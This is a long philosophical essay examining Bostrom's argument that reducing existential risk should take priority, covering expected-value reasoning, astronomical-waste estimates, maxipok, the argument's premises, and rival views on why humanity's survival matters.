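# Expected Value, Impersonal Concern and the Priority of Preventing Existential Catastrophe

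## Existential catastrophe, expected value and impersonal concern

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or survive in a state so diminished that it never reaches its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) argued that this loss would be so large that preventing it should take priority over nearly every other way of helping humanity. His argument draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people live and who they are, and on decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty.

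The best-known statement of the underlying thought is in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference between the first two is greater than the difference between the last two. He believed that most people think it is, but he thought the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction was very much greater.

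A count of deaths goes against him. In a world of eight billion people, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills 80 million more. But Parfit was counting the time that the survivors and their descendants would have had. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Shrink the billion years to a day, and ten thousand years of civilisation take up less than a second. A war that leaves 80 million people alive may leave the rest of the day intact, whereas total war removes it. (This does assume that the 80 million rebuild. If they never could, the two wars would be much closer together.)

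Parfit expected two very different groups to agree that extinction is in a class of its own. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total happiness, would object that extinction vastly reduces the possible total. Other people see little value in that total and care about the highest achievements in science, art and the advance towards a just world. They would object because those achievements lie in future centuries. Parfit's view therefore does not have to rest on adding up happy lives, although Bostrom's numerical version of the argument does.

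In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's claim about most people, using 80 per cent dead instead of 99. Among participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23 per cent of the British sample and 19 per cent of the American sample judged the step from 80 per cent dead to extinction to be greater than the first step. The British share rose to 50 per cent when a short text asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when the text promised survivors a very long and much better future. Much of the disagreement with Parfit therefore seems to come from people not thinking about the distant future. This does not explain all of it, since half of those asked to consider the long-term consequences still judged the first step greater.

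Most people regard extinction as bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of American and 70 per cent of Chinese participants called extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of each sample called it neither good nor bad. One of the reasons participants endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress, which is close to what Parfit's second group would say.

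### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom widened the subject beyond extinction by defining an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down. A civilisation that lasted as long as physics permits would not suffer an existential catastrophe by ending then.

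Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If our descendants altered themselves so much that no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*, that alone would not be a disaster. Bostrom allows that permanently preventing any such change might be an existential catastrophe. Greaves adds "sentient" to the definition of extinction that she finds best, because she thinks the capacity for wellbeing, along with intelligence, is part of what makes human survival important.

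Bostrom distinguishes four classes of catastrophe by their relation to technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, as it would in Parfit's total war. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further technological change. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can later correct this. His example is a world where machines replace biological minds and turn out to lack consciousness, leaving great wealth but arguably nobody to enjoy it. In subsequent ruination, a mature civilisation with good prospects loses them, for instance through an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials.

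An observer could in principle identify extinction or stagnation without holding any ethical view. Identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires one, because calling a future dismally flawed is a judgement about its value. Two people who agree on every fact about a technologically advanced future may therefore disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One such catastrophe might prevent a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. He also counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would treat as relatively benign. The claim that an existential catastrophe is bad therefore depends on a theory of value and on beliefs about what the future would hold, and people can reject either. Greaves mentions views that give reducing suffering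 strong priority over increasing happiness, and the opinion that humans harm other species so much that our early extinction would be a net gain. Someone who holds one of these views can accept Bostrom's definition and still deny that extinction would be a tragedy.

### Expected value and credence

Bostrom's definition leaves unclear how humanity's "potential" depends on the chances of achieving it. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has only about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so in one sense humanity has kept all its potential. But Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, and she argues that the sensible way to understand lost potential is as lost expected value.

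The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the outcomes have values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{expected value} = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots$$

Suppose a coastguard has one boat. It can go to a fishing vessel and save 10 people for certain, or go to a liner with 2,000 people aboard, where it has a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 99 per cent chance of saving no one. If each life saved counts the same, going to the fishing vessel has an expected value of 10 lives, and going to the liner has a higher expected value of 20 lives (0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0).

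The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because a coastguard who heads for the liner will very probably save nobody. The figure of 20 is an average. Over thousands of similar, independent emergencies, always going to the liner would save about twice as many people as always going to the fishing vessel. That is a weaker reason to choose the liner when the choice comes only once, and some people would send the boat to the fishing vessel without thinking they had miscalculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, the general theory behind this way of choosing, as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality. It also lists four major challenges to the theory: aversion to risk, infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, and imprecise probabilities.

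The same calculation applies to the dictatorship. If a flourishing future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, a takeover that cuts the chance of flourishing from 80 per cent to 1 per cent lowers expected value from 80 to 1, even though the best possible future is still worth 100. Similarly, if a catastrophe would destroy value *V*, a policy that lowers its probability by *d*, and changes nothing else, has an expected value of *d* × *V*. When *V* is large enough, this can exceed a guaranteed benefit of ordinary size even if *d* is tiny, and Bostrom estimates that *V* is astronomically large.

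Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean reasonable credence, the degree of confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that happens to be empty. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for your decision, even though it is empty. Probabilities of this kind change with the evidence, not with anyone's mood. Greaves remarks that it is not an existential catastrophe when a bad day leaves someone gloomy about the future of humanity.

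A reasonable credence must also allow for the chance that the experts have made a mistake. As an invented example, suppose a scientific analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of error alone then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Bostrom argues that such doubts often dominate the assessment of unlikely disasters, especially where the science is young. This is a reason not to dismiss a risk confidently, but it doesn't provide a precise alternative estimate, because the chance of an unknown error is a matter of judgement.

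### Value, duty and impersonal concern

Nothing so far establishes what anyone must do. Expected value can rank the options, but we need a further principle to determine when we must choose the highest-ranked one. Axiology is the theory of which outcomes, or which risky prospects, are better than others, while a deontic theory is about what we ought to do. An option can be better without being required or even permitted. It might be better if a surgeon killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five, but still wrong to do it, and it might be better if you gave away most of your income, but still not your duty. Longtermism is roughly the view that in some of today's most important decisions, the best options are those that are best for the long-term future. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson treats this as a claim about betterness and expressly not about what we ought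 to do. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, also separates the two questions, with one axiological thesis and one deontic thesis.

Philosophers also distinguish several kinds of concern for others, which have confusingly similar names. Impartial concern gives no extra weight to one's own family, country or generation. McMahan (1986) appealed to it when he argued that the Cold War question of whether it would be better to be red than dead was too narrow, because the interests of people outside America and of other generations also count.

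A person-affecting view holds that one outcome can be better or worse than another only by being better or worse for particular people. Such a view can be perfectly impartial. A health minister might count every person on Earth equally and still think that a child who is never conceived has lost nothing. Parfit rejected person-affecting principles as a basis for thinking about the far future because our choices affect who will exist. If we use up the world's resources, the people who live with the results in a few centuries may be people who would never have existed under a more careful policy. Our choice is then worse for none of them, yet Parfit was sure there was a moral objection to it. He concluded that we need a principle about the quality and quantity of the lives people live, rather than about what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. He called such conclusions impersonal.

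Impersonal concern, in the broad sense that Bostrom's argument needs, is concern for how good the world or humankind's history is, apart from anyone's ties, projects or claims. It can seem cold when we think about individual people. In a 2002 paper quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst wars and plagues are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he acknowledged in the same sentence how tragic they are for the people affected.

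The central claim of Bostrom's later article takes the same standpoint. He writes that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much expected value that reducing existential risk ought to dominate our decisions "whenever we act out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". The claim applies only when we act from that concern. It leaves open how often we do so, or ought to, and it does not imply that the concern should prevail over a promise to a friend or a parent's care for a child. Somebody could accept it fully and still spend most of her life acting for other reasons. Bostrom offers his rule of thumb, maxipok (maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe), only for impersonal moral action, and he grants that there are moral ends besides preventing such catastrophes.

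## The argument for putting existential risk first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom observed that taking the welfare of future generations into account multiplies the harm of an existential catastrophe by some further factor, whose size depends on how much we discount future benefits. He then gave numerical estimates of what the future might hold in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts from a seemingly different subject, what is lost by delaying space settlement.

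### The cost of delay

Stars are giving off energy, and almost all of it goes unused. If an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, each year of delay means that fewer such lives are lived. Bostrom estimated the rate of loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, taking it to have about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star could support $10^{10}$ people, slightly more than live on Earth today, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about $3 \times 10^9$ seconds, each second of delay means about $3 \times 10^{13}$ fewer lives. Bostrom states this cautiously as over ten trillion.

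The figure becomes far larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom used estimates that a star could power $10^{42}$ computing operations per second and that a human brain performs at most about $10^{17}$. One star could then power $10^{25}$ minds, and the supercluster $10^{38}$, so each second of delay loses roughly $10^{29}$ lives. This assumes that simulated people have experiences and that those experiences matter as much as ours. Bostrom supplied the biological figure for readers who would rather not assume this. He declined to use a larger estimate, of at least $10^{46}$ lives per century, because it required a civilisation to use productively everything now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

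On these figures, speeding up technological progress looks like the best cause to support. An invention whose only effect was to bring settlement forward by one second would add more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people alive today.

But settlement might never happen at all, and Bostrom argued that this possibility matters much more than the date. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. To see how the comparison works, suppose the settled future would produce value at a steady rate for $T$ years if it began now, and that it has probability $p$ of happening. An increase of $d$ in that probability exactly makes up for a delay of $D$ years when

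$$(p + d)(T - D) = pT, \quad \text{so} \quad D = \frac{dT}{p + d}.$$

Since $p + d$ cannot exceed 1, $D$ is at least $dT$. If the future lasts one billion years and risk falls by one percentage point, $D$ is at least 10 million years. Bostrom likewise writes that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

This calculation no longer includes the number of lives per second. The answer would be the same if each star could support ten people instead of ten billion, so someone who finds Bostrom's population figures absurd can still accept his conclusion about speed and safety. That conclusion depends on the future being very long compared with the delay, and on later years counting as much as earlier ones.

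The EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* supports the conclusion with a different estimate. The universe is about 10 billion years old and does not seem to be running down any faster than its age would suggest, so a year's delay might lose us one part in 10 billion of the value we could ever attain. A decade's delay would then lose a billionth, while a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe during that decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

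Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". On this view, a technology's effect on the chance of catastrophe matters more than its effect on the date of space settlement. This isn't an argument for going slowly, because a delay that leaves the risk unchanged is still a huge loss in absolute terms. If faster development lowers the total risk, the argument favours it.

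The priority of safety over speed depends on impersonal concern. On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom describes it, extinction is bad only because it makes past or present lives worse. Extinction would have cut an average of about 40 years from the lives of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He considered this a harm on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, which made it very important but not completely dominating. However, some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, perhaps through advances in medicine. Bostrom thought it overconfident to give this a probability below about 1 per cent, and the benefits to those people could be enormous. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty that people will die of old age while waiting for these benefits.

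In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to this trade-off for AI systems that far surpass human abilities. Taking the person-affecting stance, he compared developing such systems to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that even a high probability of catastrophe would often be worth accepting. This shows how much his earlier conclusion changes when we count only people who already exist. The paper does not withdraw that conclusion, because it leaves out the impersonal question, which Bostrom explains in a note he had planned to analyse but omitted for length.

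### The value of a small cut in risk

In the 2013 article, Bostrom asked how much it is worth to make existential catastrophe slightly less likely. He used a simple theory of value, which assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life of given quality and length has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He said that one could relax these assumptions, but he kept them for simplicity.

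His most conservative estimate ignores space settlement and simulated minds altogether. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a century each. Now suppose we reduce existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. That is a change of $10^{-8}$, enough to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 per cent to 80.000001 per cent. The expected gain is

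$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8 \text{ lives}.$$

That is a hundred million lives, or in Bostrom's words "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

This sum uses the number of lives the future *could* hold as the number we should expect it to hold if we avoid catastrophe. If avoiding catastrophe would give us only a one in a thousand chance of a billion-year future, and we ignore shorter futures, the expected number of lives falls to $10^{13}$ and the same cut in risk is worth 100,000 lives. Bostrom could reply that much larger futures are also possible, and that a small credence in those would bring the expectation back up. This seems right, but the sum would then include space settlement, and leaving that out was what made it conservative. The sum also applies only to a cut in the total risk over the whole future, because avoiding a disaster this century secures far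 fewer than $10^{16}$ lives if another is likely to follow in the next.

Bostrom's other estimates are much larger. He calculated that the reachable universe could support at least $10^{34}$ years of biological human life, assuming among other things that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. If future minds are mostly brain emulations, meaning detailed computer simulations of human brains, the figure rises to $10^{54}$ years of experience, or $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length. He then supposed that this last estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considered a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-20}$. These inputs give

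$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30} \text{ lives}.$$

The article, however, describes the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is $10^{20}$ lives. Bostrom's stated inputs give a figure ten billion times larger.

Correcting the slip makes his conclusion stronger, but it is a little unsettling that an error of this size makes no practical difference. That could be a sign that the conclusion is robust, or that something has gone wrong with the method if a 1 per cent credence in one speculative estimate is enough to outweigh everything else we might do.

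Bostrom then suggested that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has more expected value than any "ordinary" good, such as definitely saving a billion lives. The conservative estimate of $10^{16}$ future lives does not support this. On that estimate, saving a billion lives is worth as much as reducing the risk by $10^{-7}$, and the reduction of $10^{-8}$ in his first calculation is worth only a tenth as much. His claim about "even the tiniest" reduction requires the estimates that include lives in space, and probably simulated minds too.

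He added that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more because of its indirect effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, than because of the lives themselves. This counterintuitive claim follows from the same arithmetic. Even on the conservative estimate, the indirect effect is larger if saving those people changes the total risk by more than one in ten million, and it would be surprising if saving so many people changed it by less.

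The tiny numbers here are changes in risk that a person or project might bring about. Bostrom did not think the risk itself was tiny. He reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. He warned, however, that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

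### Maxipok and its limits

Maxipok, the practical rule Bostrom drew from these calculations, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2003 he had suggested that utilitarians could simplify their instruction to maximise expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!" The 2013 version is more cautious and is not only for utilitarians. He called it at best a rule of thumb or a "prima facie suggestion", which other considerations can override. He thought it was useful for setting priorities because, he argued, people willing to help strangers without restriction are rare, so it matters a great deal that their efforts go where they achieve the most.

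Maxipok has a similar name to maximin, the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, but the two can lead to very different choices. Suppose a government can spend its money either on defence against asteroids or on a year of public festivals. Whichever it chooses, something unstoppable might wipe out humanity next week. (Bostrom's example is a change in the state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and has been spreading towards us.) The worst case under either policy is therefore imminent extinction. Under maximin, the government should fund the festivals, since people would at least enjoy their last few days. Under maxipok, it should fund the asteroid defence, because that makes survival more likely. Bostrom remarked that maximin implies we should all start partying, which he found tempting but implausible. This objection does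 not necessarily apply to John Rawls's principle of the same name, which concerns the position of the worst-off group in society.

Maxipok also doesn't require halting technological progress. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a world that froze its technology forever for the sake of safety would have suffered one. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it stays up for longer but crashes when the tank is empty. It does better to keep up enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity, even though this uses the fuel faster.

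Another argument for maxipok depends much less on the calculations. Bostrom thought that our present understanding of value might well be confused, and that we might not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, it makes sense to ensure that later generations have the knowledge and power to work out what is worth pursuing, and that they are inclined to use that power wisely. An existential catastrophe would prevent this. The argument should appeal to people who distrust every population estimate above. However, it doesn't settle how much we should sacrifice to keep these options open, and it is much weaker if we expect later generations to use them badly.

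### The premises

Bostrom did not lay out his argument as a numbered proof. A reconstruction needs something like the following premises:

1. Value adds up across people and times. Twice as many equally good lives contain twice as much value, whenever they are lived and whether or not the people already exist.
2. The future is vast in expectation. If we avoid existential catastrophe, its expected value is enormously greater than anything at stake for the present generation alone.
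3. Expected value ranks actions, even when the probabilities involved are very small.
4. We can change the probability of existential catastrophe, and the change lasts.
5. Among futures that avoid existential catastrophe, any differences we can make are small compared with the difference between those futures and catastrophe.

If all five premises are true, anyone acting from impersonal concern should simply maximise the chance of an OK outcome. But people often defend weaker conclusions under the same heading, and these need fewer premises. Bostrom distinguished the stronger and weaker claims at the end of the 2013 article, calling existential risk reduction a dominant priority in many theories that add up value and a very important concern in many other moral theories. He said that choosing rightly reduces to following maxipok only "given certain assumptions".

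Existential risk is *very important* on almost any reasonable view. A reduction of one percentage point in the chance that a catastrophe kills all eight billion people alive today saves 80 million of them in expectation. This argument assumes that we should follow expected value at ordinary probabilities and that we can really reduce the risk during their lifetimes. It doesn't assume that the future will be long or that creating people has value. Bostrom also mentioned reasons that don't depend on adding up lives, such as a duty to pass on what we inherited from our ancestors. By the same calculation, his reduction of $10^{-8}$ saves 80 people in expectation, which is well worth doing but puts existential risk in competition with many other good causes. If we include $10^{16}$ future lives, the same reduction is worth a hundred million lives.

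So the claim that existential risk is *dominant*, meaning that reducing it outweighs ordinary ways of helping people even when our influence on it is minute, needs the first four premises or close substitutes for them. How close the substitutes must be is disputed, particularly for additivity. Bostrom said in 2003 that value need not be perfectly additive, as long as some significant component of it is sufficiently additive. For example, if variety matters as well as happiness, extra people might add less and less variety while still adding happiness in proportion to their number.

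Nick Beckstead defended a related argument in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and broke the assumption about value into smaller parts. Roughly, the value of history depends on how well each period goes, considered separately; a period with flourishing people in it is better than an empty one; and a period's value does not depend on when it occurs. Someone can accept all this without agreeing that a period's value is just the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

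In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas argue that astronomical numbers can matter even on some theories that reject additivity. Suppose we care about the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If future people vastly outnumber everyone else, doubling their number hardly changes the average, so a bigger future is scarcely any better. But if there is also an even larger background population that our choices do not affect, future people shift the average roughly in proportion to their number, almost as if we were adding up wellbeing. The argument from scale can therefore survive if both populations are astronomically large, provided that the future people are better off than the background average. Otherwise, adding them would not raise the average.

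Bostrom said that his conclusion would also survive some discounting for time, but this depends heavily on the rate. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless future of steady value is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years. Raising the chance of that future from 99 to 100 per cent would then justify a delay of just one year, instead of the 10 million years it would justify without discounting. If the discount is one part in a million per year, the same improvement justifies a delay of about 10,000 years, which is still more than we are likely to cause. The rates that economists use for ordinary public projects are therefore high enough to defeat the argument.

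Rejecting the other premises can also block dominance. A person who ignores all probabilities below one in a million will give no weight to a $10^{-8}$ cut in risk, however many lives depend on it. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that theories which add up value face important unresolved problems about infinite values and extremely small chances, and he did not try to solve them there. He can avoid some of the trouble with small chances if we can reduce the risk by larger amounts, such as a lasting cut of one percentage point.

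To conclude that we should *simply maximise the chance of an OK outcome*, we also need to claim that differences among OK futures are comparatively small. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, and count catastrophe as worth zero. The expected value of the future is then $P \times K$. Maximising $P$ is the same as maximising $P \times K$ only if our actions have little effect on $K$. Suppose $P$ is 80 per cent and $K$ is 100, so the expected value is 80. A policy that raises $P$ by one percentage point brings this to 81, while one that makes every OK future 2 per cent better brings it to 81.6. Under maxipok, we should choose the first policy, although the second has more expected value.

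In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed that Bostrom's argument makes humanity's long-term potential extremely important, but denied that it gives strong evidence for reducing existential risk as the best way to promote that potential. His later post *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* sets out the standard argument in six steps, ending with the claim that what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk. It then rewrites the last three steps to be about changes in humanity's "development trajectory". The reasoning works just as well, so the vastness of the future doesn't favour one version over the other.

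The version about trajectories also does not need to assume that creating people is valuable, if we accept that improving the quality of life of a hundred times as many future people is a hundred times as important. Someone who thinks that extinction deprives nobody of anything could still regard the distant future as overwhelmingly important without giving special weight to preventing extinction. Sittler notes in *The expected value of the long-term future* that related arguments have led different writers to different priorities, including reducing extinction risk, shaping humanity's long-run trajectory and preventing severe suffering.

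In a comment quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many equally plausible futures lie in between. The paper argues that the division is not that sharp. If so, the first four premises could all be true and maxipok would still sometimes recommend the worse policy.

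## What concern for humankind as a whole is concern for

The first premise of the argument, that value adds up across people and times, does not follow from caring impersonally about humankind as a whole. You can care about the Welsh language and want people to go on speaking it without thinking it would be twice as good if twice as many people did. Concern for humankind might similarly be concern for humankind itself, meaning its continued existence, shared projects and history. Or it might be concern for the total value of all the lives that humans and their descendants will ever live.

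Bostrom's calculations measure a sum, but in the same article he quotes at length the philosopher Robert Adams, whose concern for humanity is closer to concern for the Welsh language.

Even if humanity never goes extinct, billions of people will die, many of them horribly. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because so many flourishing lives could follow, and others because humanity is a valuable thing that we should conserve. Bostrom's argument depends heavily on who is right. If what matters is the total value of future lives, and those lives are mostly good, then extinction is very bad, its badness grows in proportion to the number of lives lost, and, given his other premises, preventing it takes priority over all other impersonal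 aims. Someone who cares about humankind itself may accept that extinction is very bad but reject the other two conclusions.

### Humankind itself

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), Adams proposed that ethics about the distant future should start from a commitment to the human future as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. Among these projects he included the search for a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of science and philosophy, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Continuity is central to this view. Adams thought that the shape of human history matters beyond how well off people are at any one time, just as the shape of a person's whole life has an interest beyond that of any single experience in it. He wrote that we owe this project some loyalty, and also respect, which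 he thought we would owe even if we came from another planet and had some understanding of it.

Jonathan Bennett expressed a similar attitude in 1978, when he wrote that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. He regarded this as a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason that others should accept. His main example is science, in which individuals with rather dim powers of understanding have found a way to make progress together over centuries. He thinks the goals that justify continuing the story must be things that make life worth living, such as knowledge and beauty. Justice is more urgent, but he does not think it can justify continuing the story. If there are people, we should make sure that none of them goes hungry, but that is no reason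 for there to be people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argued that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He compared it to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He thought humanity was special because of a set of capacities that includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the making of art and science, and a sense of history. On his view, anyone who responds properly to such value will be disposed to ensure that humanity survives and flourishes. Frick did not think we should keep humanity going whatever the circumstances. If future lives would not be worth living, that would presumably outweigh or cancel the reason to preserve it.

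Samuel Scheffler started from what people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also used the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile, so nobody dies early but nobody new is born. He expected many activities to lose their point in these scenarios. A researcher might give up on a cure for cancer that was decades away, and even writing a novel might seem less worthwhile. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his conclusion that the imminent disappearance of the human race threatens our ability to lead "value-laden lives" far more than the prospect of our own deaths does. As Hiller notes, this is a claim about what we value, not an attempt to prove that future people are valuable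 in some more objective sense.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, distinguishes four kinds of reason for wanting the chain of generations to continue. We have reasons of interest, because the value of much of what we do depends on people coming after us, and reasons of love, because many of us love humanity. Reasons of valuation come from the other things we treasure that would vanish with humanity, such as beautiful singing, friendship and hilarious jokes. We also have reasons of reciprocity, because future people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for some of the value of our lives.

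In her review of the book, Greaves doubts that it offers a real alternative to the broadly utilitarian account. If a reason of interest is just that my own life goes better when I expect successors, it is a prudential reason, and she finds it somewhat grotesque to dwell on that when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that he means this, and says that future people do not matter to us solely because we have an interest in their survival. Greaves answers that reasons of interest then add nothing to the fact that future people matter. She is also unimpressed by reasons of love, because telling people that they love humanity describes their concern but does not justify it. If we love humanity because we recognise that future people matter, she argues, the utilitarian facts about their welfare are what justify our concern.

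That last step seems too quick, because humanity might be worth loving for the final value that Frick describes, which is not a sum of anyone's welfare. Greaves's objection is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive Frick's conclusion from psychology alone.

Most of Scheffler's reasons are also of the wrong kind to support Bostrom's claim, which is only about what we should do from impersonal concern. They come from our attachments, and a visitor from another planet with no attachment to, for example, human singing would not share them. Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons may also favour prolonging it for a time but will probably come to favour a quicker end, leaving our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict. Frick's reasons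 do not depend on attachment, and neither does the part of Adams's view that would apply to visitors from space. Scheffler also recognises some reasons of this kind, based on humanity's own value.

### Whether the date of the end matters

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) denied that it matters from an impersonal standpoint whether extinction comes sooner or later. He thought it reasonable for people to want successors who will think about them and their work, and he regarded this wish as part of a good life. But people have this wish from their own place in history, so it does not show that a longer human history is better than a shorter one.

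His doubt is hard to dismiss because humanity will die out eventually, and some generation will then have to live without successors. Postponing extinction by a thousand years spares the present generation that experience but passes it to a later one. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, argues that preferring an earlier end is coherent and need not come from a dislike of people.

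A nuclear war would still matter on Lenman's position. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) uses the name "equivalence views" for positions on which extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. On such a view, killing eight billion people is as bad as eight billion killings, which is bad enough to justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. But extinction would not be bad at all if it happened because people stopped having children and nobody suffered from it.

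If humanity's value gives us no reason to want more people alive at once, it is unclear why it should give us a reason to want more people one after another. Frick replied that we can cherish, protect and respect a valuable thing without wanting more instances of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last but doesn't want a second one. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that people, unlike the Sphinx, die, so humanity would go extinct if we respected the value of *humans* without making more of them. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones.

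The forest analogy seems to support Frick. A forester who plants saplings for the sake of the forest has a reason to plant enough of them, but no reason to plant as many as the ground will hold. Similarly, concern for humanity could give us a reason to have successors without giving us a reason to have as many as possible. The date of humanity's end also matters, even though an end is certain. A vandal who burns a painting today is not excused because the paint would have crumbled in five hundred years. This is a reasonable answer to Lenman on whether duration matters. It is less clear that value increases in proportion to duration, so that two thousand more years are worth twice as much as one thousand.

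### Numbers, duration and replacement

Suppose there are two possible futures of equal length, with equally good lives and the same achievements, but one has twice as many people. Extinction would be twice as great a loss in the more populous future if the sum is what matters, but about the same loss in both if humanity matters in the way the forest does. The second view still requires some critical mass of people. Finneron-Burns illustrates this with a disaster that leaves one man and one woman who can survive and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. Most people would ask what the point of such survival was. Above the critical mass, however, extra people may add little, in which case the difference between Bostrom's estimates of $10^{16}$ and $10^{52}$ future lives would hardly affect how bad extinction is.

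Knutzen's view also weakens the link between how bad extinction would be and how many future lives it would prevent. If humanity could complete its important business in ten thousand years, on this view the rest of a billion-year future would give us no further reason to avoid extinction. Knutzen could answer that the work has no end, and Adams described the quests for scientific and philosophical understanding as potentially endless. But an endless task can still bring diminishing returns, and twice as many scientists may not discover twice as much that is worth knowing.

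In one possible future, humanity lasts a billion years, with ten million people alive at a time and each living for a hundred years, which makes $10^{14}$ lives. In another, $2 \times 10^{14}$ people all live during the same century, after which humanity ends. If all the lives are equally good, summing their value makes the short future twice as good. Frick's view favours the long one, since humanity is the thing to preserve. Adams would probably agree, though his reasons depend on what people do with the time. If nothing changed in a billion years, humanity would be preserved but most of its projects would not advance.

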